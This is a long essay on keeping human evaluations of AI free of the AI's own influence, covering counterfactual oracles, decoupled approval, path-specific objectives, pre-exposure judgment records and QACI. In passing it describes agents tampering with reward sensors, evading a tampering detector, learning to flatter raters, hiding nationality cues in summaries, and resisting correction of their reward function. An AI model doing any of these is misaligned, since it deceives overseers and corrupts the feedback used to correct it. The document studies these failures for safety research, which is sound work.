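A published forecast *p* would have come true if *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 4.2 / 0.4 = 10.5. An oracle that learned from the results of its published forecasts would approach 10.5 in steps. A forecast of 6 would lead to a profit of 7.8, the next forecast of 7.8 would lead to 8.88, and so on. The forecasts would become more accurate while pushing the profit toward a level 75% above what the company would have earned without a published forecast.

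Both 6 and 10.5 are correct, but they answer different questions. An investor needs to know what will happen once the forecast is public, so 6 would be misleading. Certification more often needs the figure that would hold if no forecast were announced. If the quantity is the share of people who approve of an AI's values, a self-fulfilling forecast would include any approval the forecast itself had created. An insulated answer is therefore a good baseline, but it doesn't reliably predict how people will feel once the AI is in use.

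Armstrong and O'Rourke's design has recently drawn an objection on this point. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggested asking a predictive AI for the probability of an event on the assumption that its answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead describe a predictor that also forecasts the effects of its own answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the assumption of no influence is false as soon as someone reads the answer, so the answer describes a world other than the real one.

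Asking for a forecast that stays true after publication causes a different problem, because several forecasts may qualify. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. A forecast of 10% would come true if announced, and so would a forecast of 90%. An oracle that picks one sets her chances of success, and could do so to serve hidden goals. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values determined by a fixed mathematical rule, so that it has nothing to choose. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the set is a range from the figure if the oracle gives no answer to the self-fulfilling figure that repeated asking would reach. For the company, that range would be 6 to 10.5. A certifier could also use the width of such a range to judge how much the oracle's answer could affect the outcome.

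### Repeated questions, rival oracles and missing checks

Someone whose answer is erased will be tempted to ask again. Suppose they put the question to a second oracle and read its forecast of 6. The company then earns 7.8, and the automatic system scores the first oracle against 7.8. If people always ask again until they get an answer they can read, and the oracles' forecasts come to account for this, their best answers rise to 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a rule that nobody may ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. A developer could also design the oracle to forecast as if all later answers will be erased too. But a person who has received ten blanks in a row may behave oddly, and the oracle's answers would then describe that odd situation.

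Rival oracles cause the same problem even when everyone follows the rule. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that if several organisations run oracles with separate random draws, an erasure at one does not hide the others' forecasts. Each oracle then trains on outcomes that the others have influenced. In the company example, two banks' oracles could raise each other's forecasts toward 10.5. A shared random draw would fix this by erasing every oracle's answer at once, but competitors and anyone else whose AI comments on the same question would have to agree to it.

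Questions with no automatic check are a bigger obstacle for certification. A question about whether a medical treatment works can be answered usefully only if somebody tests the treatment during erasures, and no instrument measures whether an AI's values are good enough. A developer could instead ask something measurable, such as what score an insulated panel would give the AI after reading a month of its logs, and convene the panel whenever an erasure occurs. The oracle would then be predicting the panel's verdict, including any mistakes. For questions that people can only judge after acting on the answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a different design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which restricts the AI to a short list of permitted answers.

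The automatic check also has to be secure. Alex Turner objected in the forum discussion that the scorer is a physical machine, which a capable AI might tamper with. The post's defender replied that a program comparing a stored number with an independently recorded outcome gives an AI much less to manipulate than a human reader does. This reply seems right, but it shows only that the risk is smaller.

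### Learning about one situation from another

The counterfactual oracle is one case of decoupling, which means arranging feedback so that an action cannot affect the judgment used to score it. The general version goes back to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The paper starts from a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which is that a program learns how good a situation is only while it is in it. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot gets readings about the shower only while standing in it, so nothing contradicts them. A user who rates a flattering chatbot straight after being flattered has a similar problem.

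Everitt and colleagues prove that no learning method can overcome corrupted feedback without some limit on how the feedback can go wrong. They compare a world in which every situation has a true reward between 0 and 1 with a mirror world in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*. If the feedback in the mirror world is distorted to match the feedback in the first, a program receives the same numbers in both and behaves identically. Its true rewards in the two worlds then add up to the number of steps it takes, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. If there is no limit on how an AI may have influenced people, their approval is equally uninformative.

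Decoupled reinforcement learning lets the program learn about one situation while it is in another. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them distorts the program's readings. If the program reads 0 for the first room and 1 for the second, and gets the same readings in both rooms, those must be the true values, because otherwise both rooms would be distorting. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program can read each room's value only while in that room. The same readings, 0 and 1, then rule out only one of the four possibilities, that the first room is worth 1 and the second 0.

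More generally, if at most *q* situations distort the feedback, the program can learn a true reward if it can observe that reward from a situation known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* situations. With more than 2*q* situations, it can use a majority vote. By the same logic, if the AI had won over two of five groups of judges, the other three could outvote them.

The analogy with judges is imperfect. The vote works because undistorted readings always agree, but honest judges often disagree about values. Everitt and colleagues consider their limit plausible for faulty sensors, and suggest that systematic errors in human evaluation need different assumptions. If every group has the same distortion, a majority vote will reproduce it.

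### Approval for an action the AI did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found a way to decouple feedback without asking about distant situations. Their AI learns from approval, which is a person's view of how good an action is overall, including its later consequences, so it only needs to choose the action with the highest approval now.

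One way to protect the feedback would be to have the AI describe each action and wait for a score before acting. The action could not then affect its own score, although a persuasive description still could. But a person would have to approve every step in advance. Decoupled approval avoids the wait. At each step the AI draws two actions independently from its policy, the set of probabilities by which it chooses. It carries out one of them, *a*, and asks for approval of the other, *k*. The training update is

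*θ* ← *θ* + *α* · *d* · ∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*),

where *θ* stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy *π*, *s* is the current situation, *α* is the step size and *d* is the score the AI receives for *k*. The last factor is the direction of change that makes *k* more likely. A high score therefore makes *k* more likely, and *a* gets no credit even if it inflated the score.

Using the numbers from plans X and Y, suppose an assistant can give a frank answer, which the user would normally rate 7, or a flattering one, which the user would normally rate 4. Flattery also puts the user in such a good mood that they add 5 to whatever they rate next. In ordinary training the frank answer gets 7 and the flattering one gets 9, so the assistant learns to flatter. Now suppose training uses decoupled approval and the assistant currently flatters half the time. Whichever answer the user is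 asked to rate, there is a 50% chance they have just been flattered, which adds 2.5 on average. The frank answer then averages 9.5 and the flattering one 6.5, so the frank answer keeps the 3-point lead it would have if flattery had no effect on ratings.

In the general proof, the score is *d* = *δ* + *c*, where *δ* is the honest approval of *k* and *c* is the distortion caused by *a*. Because the AI draws *a* and *k* independently, the distortion's average contribution to the update is the average of *c* times the average of ∇ log *π*(*k* | *s*). The second average is always zero because the probabilities must add up to one, so on average the AI learns what it would have learned from honest approval.

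The proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to the score of every action the person rates. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action is "self-aggrandizing", meaning that it raises scores specifically for itself, and persuasion often works this way. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, for example, the chatbot promoted one particular fund rather than funds in general.

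Suppose flattery raises ratings by 5, but only ratings of flattering answers. If the assistant flatters a share *q* of the time, the flattering answer gets 4 + 5*q* on average and the frank one gets 7. At *q* = 0.5 the frank answer still scores higher, 7 to 6.5. Above *q* = 0.6 the flattering answer scores higher, and training then makes flattery more common. In this example decoupling protects an assistant that starts out mostly frank, but not one that already flatters most users. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee also holds when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

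The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10 points.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, plus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
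| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval results in the table come from agents trained with the policy-gradient algorithm. With Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from approval itself. Agents that learned from approval did not look for chances to tamper, though they took the ones they came across, and decoupling prevented most of that remaining tampering. Penalising detected tampering backfired, because the agent learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. Training a model against a manipulation detector could likewise teach it to manipulate in ways the detector misses.

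These are averages over two training runs, and the approval came from a program that had already learned the task with secure rewards. The experiment shows that decoupling can work when an agent tampers with a measuring device, but it had no human judge to persuade. Decoupled approval would also be harder for a human to give, because they would have to imagine the consequences of an action that nobody took.

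### Leaving people's beliefs out of the calculation

An AI can have an incentive to change people even when its feedback is accurate. A system that recommends articles and earns a point per click does better if its users develop predictable tastes, and the resulting clicks are real. Farquhar and colleagues call users' tastes a "delicate" state because it is hard to specify which tastes a system should reward, and deliberate attempts to influence them can easily do harm. Political beliefs are another delicate state.

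Their solution, the path-specific objective, is to reward an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate state. The AI chooses the action *a* that maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z_ā*),

where *U* is the total reward, *Z* is the delicate state, and *Z_ā* is the value that *Z* would have had if the AI had taken some default action *ā*. The AI plans as though nothing it does could change people's tastes, though in reality it may still change them.

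Their example is a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path. The robot can push the person into the river, which carries no reward or penalty in itself. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, takes the short way and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the robot did. By that calculation, pushing the person and then taking the short way would earn nothing, so it goes the long way and gets 1.

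The method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty, although in this example the designers could have penalised barging. The method does not make the robot considerate. In one version, the robot takes a random action 10% of the time, and if it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path.

To apply this to persuasion, a developer must estimate what people would have believed if the AI had given some default answer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, modelling how the delicate state (here, people's beliefs) normally changes, or holding that state at its starting value. When there is more than one time step, experiments alone generally cannot determine the quantities the method needs, so the developer has to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions. As long as the estimate does not depend on the AI's action,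 even a poor model of people's beliefs removes the incentive to change them, but it may cause the AI to do its job badly.

Holding an AI's standard of success fixed can give the AI a reason to resist correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses agents that judge possible futures by their present reward function, and so gain nothing by changing it to one that is easier to satisfy. But some of these agents take into account that a new reward function would change their later behaviour, which gives them a reason to prevent any change. In one example, such an agent avoids its user and keeps gathering rocks. An AI that scores futures by people's present values might likewise have a reason to stop those people from correcting it.

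### Newer schemes, from 2025 on

Developers have since tried approval-based training on language models. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in which each step earned credit only for its own score and not for what later steps achieved. In one test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With the new method, it did not use nationality.

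The hidden signals came back when the researchers scored each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model then made the decision. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on its results. But this rewards the AI for making the step look good, and the researchers acknowledge that their method leaves an incentive to mislead the person who rates the current action. The method removes the incentive to influence an evaluator gradually over many steps, but it doesn't protect against a single persuasive message.

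People who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to guess how it will turn out, and the AI's words can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and Liu (2025) therefore show evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Their analysis suggests that this helps even when the AI's own model of the world supplies the outcome. Models trained this way did better on three tests of truthfulness and trustworthiness than models trained on ordinary human feedback.

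The better approach depends on the kind of manipulation. Judging advice after seeing its outcome helps against flattery and bad sales advice, because a customer who can see the losses is harder to fool. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn that it can also reward longer schemes whose results only look good. Neither approach solves the certification problem when an AI has changed someone's values, since that person may approve of both the advice and the outcome.

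Bengio and colleagues try to remove the incentive from all of training for the Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts without having goals of its own. In their method, consequence-invariant training, every update depends on a fixed set of data and the system's starting assumptions, never on what happened after someone used a prediction. The data also distinguish facts from claims. A persuasive essay is recorded as something a particular person wrote, which the system has to explain but need not believe or imitate.

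Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals. That predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training rewards it. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the method for sorting facts from claims is so far only a list of requirements. The earlier Scientist AI proposal was to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That imagined scenario may contradict the system's data, in which case any probability could look valid. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle instead learns from cases where its answer really was erased.

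### Persuasion without a motive

Even a perfect version of these schemes would let an AI persuade people by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt showed this in a simulation of article recommendations, where users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

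Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that unplanned side effects are unlikely to harm it. Stability is hard to prove, though a single bad example can disprove it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. This is less reassuring when the influence comes from a widely used AI, which might push many people in the same direction at once.

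Accidental persuasion should still do less damage to certification than deliberate persuasion. An AI that gains from approval pushes its judges toward approving. Without that incentive, it could sway them toward either approval or rejection, and some of the errors may cancel out. But the errors could still favor approval, because a fluent, confident style may win trust even if nobody trained the AI to seek it.

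The trained model may also fail to pursue the objective that its developers chose. Models with different aims can get the same scores, as with the honest reporter and the human simulator. In one example from the discussion of counterfactual oracles, one model tries to make its answer match the outcome, while another tries to make the scoring machine report a match. They behave identically until the second gets a chance to tamper with the machine. A model might also aim for good scores on future questions, which would give it a reason to influence its readers. Contributors to the discussion disagreed about how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model. Bengio and colleagues add that models trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives.

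Random erasures offer limited protection against a model with its own reasons to persuade. If one answer in 100 is erased, the model's first manipulative message has a 99% chance of reaching a reader, and training can discourage only the erased messages, which nobody read.

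## Judgments recorded before exposure

Someone who has read an AI's case for itself can't go back to being an insulated judge, but they can compare their current view with one they wrote down beforehand, which is more reliable than memory. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate products after reading a description, again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after reading the reviews themselves. Some saw the summary first, and others saw the reviews first. The summary had more influence on people who saw it first. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had changed their ratings more. The researchers could see this only because they had collected a rating at every stage.

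### One record, two uses

A certifier can count only the judgment recorded before exposure. The AI then can't persuade the judge to give it a better score, but the judge can't learn anything from the AI either. Alternatively, the certifier can use the record as a baseline for measuring later change. The judge hears everything and may change their mind, and if they do, someone investigates why.

The marker is needed because agreement alone is ambiguous. A judge who agrees with the AI may have followed it or may have reached the same view unaided. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore assumes that researchers know what a person would have predicted before seeing the AI's recommendation. When judgments are numbers, a common measure is the weight of advice:

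(final judgment − first judgment) / (AI's judgment − first judgment).

The weight a person gives the AI's advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt the AI's answer. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI's estimate is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. The average weight in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, was 0.51. The pull toward the AI appeared whether following it would have improved the estimate or made it worse.

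A judgment recorded before exposure can show that a person's view later changed, but not that the AI changed it. People also revise their views because they have had longer to think, and separating the two causes requires a comparison group that was not exposed to the AI.

### A protocol, step by step

Suppose the county with the rural clinics asks a resident named Carla to judge whether its AI's priorities are good enough to guide the health budget.

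County staff first settle the question, the evidence and the criteria. The evidence is a random sample of 40 past recommendations with their results. One criterion is that the AI should not improve an average by putting heavy burdens on a few people. If staff left the criteria open, the AI could gain Carla's approval by changing her mind about what matters.

Carla then studies the evidence, does whatever research she wants, and records a score, her confidence and her reasons. She gives the AI 3 out of 10 because four of the recommendations put heavy burdens on small groups. The form should let her answer "I don't know", since people seem less willing to say so once an AI has given an answer. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. When correct answers earned money,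 the figures were 39% and 7%. A yes-or-no form would also hide the difference between someone who started out undecided and later approved and someone who approved all along.

The judge also needs enough time, because a rushed first judgment may be a poor baseline. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. With 30 minutes, people who worked alone for at least the first 20 wrote better essays than people who had a chatbot from the start, but with only 10 minutes, the chatbot users did better.

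Someone other than Carla or the AI's developer locks the record away before she talks to the AI for two hours. Afterwards she answers the same questions on the same scale and lists what changed her mind. Her score is now 8. The AI told her that most of the patients who bore the heavy burdens had agreed to them in advance, and convinced her that heavy burdens on a few people are acceptable if the average gain is large enough.

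Finally, a reviewer who hasn't talked to the AI goes through the changes. The reviewer can look up the patients' consent in the county's files, and if it is there, that part of the rise is legitimate. Carla's new view about heavy costs is different, because the AI has changed the standard by which she judges it. The reviewer can ask her to score the AI again under the original standard. If she then gives it a 6, three points of the rise came from new facts and two from the new standard. The county can then accept the first three points and debate whether to accept the other two.

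Parts of this protocol are already in use. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software for assessing documents that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before they can open the AI's. The software then shows the two evaluations side by side and logs the reviewers' comments. The developers demonstrated it on one research paper and did not test whether this order improves reviewers' judgment.

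### Fingerprints before suspects

Forensic scientists have worked on the same problem for longer. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The first examiner had marked seven points on the print from the scene and, after seeing Mayfield's print, reinterpreted five of them to fit it. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

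Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that neither expertise nor willpower protects people from bias, so laboratories should control the order in which examiners see things. An examiner should describe the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's, and jurors should hear a recording before reading the transcript. The formal version of this procedure, linear sequential unmasking, also limits the changes examiners may make after seeing the suspect's material and requires them to document those changes (*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*). An expanded version covers other kinds of expert judgment. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should begin with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers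 laboratories a worksheet for doing this in real cases.

*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) provides the best data on how examiners revise their first record. In the study, 170 practising examiners each received 22 pairs of prints. The software showed only the crime-scene print until the examiner had marked its features, then revealed the comparison print and stored every later change. Every examiner made some changes, and when examiners declared a match, they had added or deleted points on the crime-scene print in 90.3% of cases.

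Nearly all those matches were correct, so a reviewer who treated any change as suspicious would have raised many false alarms. Some revision is also useful. A second print from the same finger can draw attention to real details that the examiner missed, so some experts prefer to go back and forth between the prints. But the study's one false match stood out because the examiner had added almost all of the matching points after seeing the comparison print. Carla's reviewer could likewise check how much her approval depends on reasons she got from the AI, by asking whether she would still approve without them.

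Making a detailed record can affect the outcome. Examiners in this study judged some prints too poor to support a match, then declared a match anyway in 26% of cases where the comparison print came from the same finger. In the researchers' earlier work, which did not require detailed marking, the figure was 1.8%. Perhaps detailed marking helped examiners see more, or encouraged them to draw conclusions they would not otherwise have drawn.

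*Resolving latent conflict* (Rairden, Garrett and colleagues, 2018) describes verification, the last stage of a fingerprint examination, in which a second examiner repeats the work. This is a stricter check than reading through the first examiner's changes, and a county with enough residents could do the same.

### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

Experiments with AI advice are a closer guide to AI persuasion than fingerprint studies, because a fingerprint contains no argument. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions alongside each image. The other eight recorded a diagnosis first, then saw the AI's conclusions and could revise.

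The eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of the ones where they had disagreed with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, they agreed 65% of the time, compared with 71% for radiologists who saw the flag from the start. The gap was 11 points for minor findings but only 2 points for findings that needed urgent care, so experts may already resist the AI better when they think the answer matters.

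Whether this helped depended on whether the AI was right. For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, accuracy was as follows:

| | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first lowered performance by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it improves performance overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. The differences are small and come from few people, so the threshold is very rough. But it explains why a hospital with a well-tested AI might reasonably show its advice at once, while a certifier who doesn't yet know how good the AI is has more reason to ask for a first judgment.

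Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether it helps to have people record a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues cite one that found slightly better predictions, one that found no difference, and one that found people followed wrong advice less often. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites another that found no difference in accuracy, along with evidence that people who see the AI's recommendation first feel more confident and decide faster.

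Committing to a judgment first doesn't seem to train people to judge better later, either. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 Americans practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, and others began with the evidence. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without the AI. The evidence-first group did no better, and the estimated difference slightly favoured the answer-first group.

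### Protection or stubbornness

The radiologists' refusal to change their judgments could mean that they resisted a bad influence or that they had stopped listening. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that help distinguish these explanations. In its last experiment, 86 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In one condition, they first answered alone, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then switch.

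People switched answers 59% of the time when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, but 16% of the time when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. So they showed some stubbornness, but also a good deal of ability to tell when the AI was right.

These rates show when a certifier should use the first judgment as the verdict. Let *c* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Letting people revise improves accuracy if

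0.59*c* > 0.16(1 − *c*),

that is, if *c* is above about 0.21. In this experiment it was about 0.64, and revision raised accuracy from roughly 88% to 93%. Holding people to their first answers would have thrown that gain away. But the AI here gave a one-word answer and had no stake in the result. If an AI could win over people who were right as easily as people who were wrong, the threshold would rise to 0.5. And if it argued hardest where it had something to hide, *c* could be well below that.

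A weakness of the design was that nothing prompted people to look again when they had already made the same mistake as the AI on their own, which happened on about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong. A reviewer who examines only the judgments that changed would likewise miss a judge who trusted the AI too much from the start.

People who are surer of their first judgment seem less likely to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. For someone with an even chance of switching, one more point would lower that chance to about 37%. This was an exploratory analysis of only 27 people, but it is a good reason to record confidence along with the verdict. People also often discount advice that is far from their first view, according to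 research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), although clinicians in one study moved toward an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. The pathologists described above moved about halfway to the AI's figure despite having made their own estimate first.

Committing to a judgment first therefore makes people harder to persuade, for both good and bad reasons. This protection is unreliable, and an AI that can hold a two-hour conversation would probably overcome more of the resistance than these brief recommendations did. There is a stronger case for using the recorded judgment as a marker, because it still shows what the judge originally thought even if the AI persuades them.

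### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested whether giving judges time to check an AI's claims is an effective safeguard. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they recorded a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and recorded a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and recorded a third. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

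Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Beginners researching a difficult subject often find nothing either way, but these participants took that as support. Half the participants also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research, but the questions didn't help. Experts judged only 39% of them likely to lead a beginner toward the right answer.

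Participants' final judgments were right 73 to 74% of the time, no better than if they had copied GPT-4. Because everyone gave a first judgment, the experiment can't show whether giving one protected anybody. It does show why a marker is useful, because with only the final probabilities the researchers would have seen people who had studied a question and reached a confident answer, with no sign that the AI's answer had influenced their research. The experiment also suggests that Carla should do her research before she talks to the AI, when she doesn't yet have an answer to confirm.

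A more awkward problem is that judges may know the AI's position before they start. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone judging whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share human values. This person already knows what the model will claim, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so often right about other things. A judgment recorded before the first conversation would already reflect that trust.

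### Values from before the AI

The protocol compares judgments made a few hours or weeks apart. Some proposals use a much longer interval and would hold an AI to the values people had before any AI could have shaped those values.

The most precise of these is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, which the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake proposed in 2022 and set out mathematically in 2023. Before anyone switches the AI on, a computer stores a file of random data, called the question. A researcher then works for a fixed interval, perhaps a day, and saves a second file, called the answer. The contents of the two files matter little, because the files are used to identify a particular person at a particular time. The AI's goal depends on what the answer file would have contained if the question file had held some other text.

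That other text might be "What should the AI aim for?" Nobody could answer this properly in a day, but the researcher could write some notes and a further question, which would become the question file for another imaginary run of the same day. A long enough chain of such days would give the researcher as much time to think as they needed, and the last answer would be a precise goal. Nobody runs the chain, so the AI has to work out as best it can where it would lead.

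QACI fixes in advance the person whose judgment counts, rather than an opinion. An AI switched on in June can't influence what a researcher would have written in March, and it gains nothing by persuading anyone in June. Christiano's imaginary thinker of 2012 was equally beyond an AI's influence, but Leake ties the thinking to a real event. That creates a new risk, because the AI has to identify the right files and the right day within its own model of the world, and would pursue the wrong goal if it got them wrong. A mistaken but appealing idea could also pass from one imaginary day to the next, because each day starts from the previous day's notes. Nobody has built an AI that pursues this kind of goal.

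A cruder way to consult the past is to train a language model only on text from before some date. In December 2025, Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of such models built for historical research, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. A developer could do the same with text from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and ask the model to assess a newer AI's conduct. The newer AI couldn't have influenced the text the model was trained on. But misdated documents and modern introductions to old books can add later ideas to that text. Such a model also imitates what people published, which is not the same as what most people thought or what they would have concluded with more time.

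Suppose a company wants to sell conversations with an imitation of a customer's dead mother. A survey from 1913 would not cover this. A model with a 1913 cut-off would produce an answer if somebody explained the technology to it, and Leake's researcher could think about the question for as long as the chain lasted, but both would need an explanation from the present. Their answers will probably depend on whether the product is described as a comfort to the bereaved or as a forgery. If the AI under assessment writes the description, it influences judgments that were supposed to predate it.

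The errors of the time are a worse problem. In 1913 most countries did not let women vote, and Ranke-4B's developers warn that their models reproduce the racism, antisemitism and misogyny of the sources. An AI held to those values would have resisted changes that almost everybody now welcomes. Longer reflection might have corrected some of the errors, since the arguments for women's suffrage were already in print. But some people needed to see what happened when women voted, and no amount of thinking in 1913 could have shown them that. A record from 2022 looks much safer mainly because people today share most of its opinions and can't tell which are mistakes.

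These objections count mostly against using old values to decide who is right. Even the 1913 record is useful for showing where opinion has changed. Somebody who asks why opinion on women's suffrage changed will find decades of campaigning by women and a long run of elections in which the predicted harms didn't occur, and will see no reason to reverse the change. If people in 2035 are happy for AI systems to decide criminal cases, and the records show that people rejected the idea in 2022, somebody who asks why might find good evidence from tests of the systems, or might find that the systems had spent ten years telling people how fair they were. The same comparison could also help check for slower drift in the culture as a whole.

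### Whether earlier preferences should win

The argument for giving earlier preferences priority is that the AI didn't produce them, whereas it may have produced the later approval.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein addresses a milder form of this problem. He defends "nudges", which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without forbidding anything, on condition that they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In a 2018 article he argued that this test works if people had a clear preference beforehand, as when a navigation system guides a driver to their chosen destination. It mostly works if people wanted help with self-control. It fails if the nudge shapes the preference that people later use to judge it. An employee whose firm enrols them in one pension plan may come to like it, but might have liked a different plan just as much, so their satisfaction can't show which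 plan the firm should have chosen.

An AI that could make people content with either of two sets of values would create the same difficulty on a larger scale. A record of people's judgments before exposure helps if they already had a clear view. If they had never thought about the question, the record may contain only guesses, and a certifier who insisted on it would be treating arbitrary answers as authoritative.

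L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) provides the best argument against deferring to the earlier self. Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. In Paul's best-known example, someone has the chance to become a vampire. They can't know beforehand what the new life would be like. Their friends who have become vampires are all delighted, but becoming vampires changed those friends' preferences. Paul concludes that nobody can make such a choice rationally by predicting how much they would enjoy the result, though they can ask whether they want to find out who they would become.

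Ten years of living with a capable AI might be an experience of this kind. If so, neither the judgments people recorded beforehand nor their later contentment can settle whether it was good. But people can still record beforehand whether they want to go through something that will probably change their values, and on what terms. They can answer that without predicting the result.

Other philosophers focus less on when a person held a value than on how they acquired it. John Christman argued in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to the process. Their reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and other impairments. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) compares two professors. Ann came to value hard work through her own choices over many years. Beth values it just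 as much, but only because her dean hired brainwashers to make her more like Ann. Examining what the two women now value would not reveal a difference, but Mele argues that Beth's new values are not autonomous because the process bypassed her ability to control her own mental life.

Under both accounts, the AI may change Carla's mind by showing her the patients' consent forms, but not by wearing her down with flattery. Christman's test is vulnerable if Carla applies it after the AI has changed her, since a good enough manipulator might leave her approving of how she was manipulated. To address this, the protocol could have judges list, before exposure, which kinds of influence they would accept. The reviewer would then compare the conversation log with Carla's list. The reviewer also needs the log for Mele's test, because the two scores alone don't show whether the AI reasoned with Carla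 or bypassed her reasoning.

The way a value was formed can also be a reason to doubt the earlier value. Carla may already have picked up a distrust of machines from films, or a faith in them from advertising. Her record is a good baseline for measuring this AI's influence because she made it before that influence began. But other people had already influenced her, so we can't assume in general that the record is closer to what she really values.

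## Comparison with people the AI has not reached

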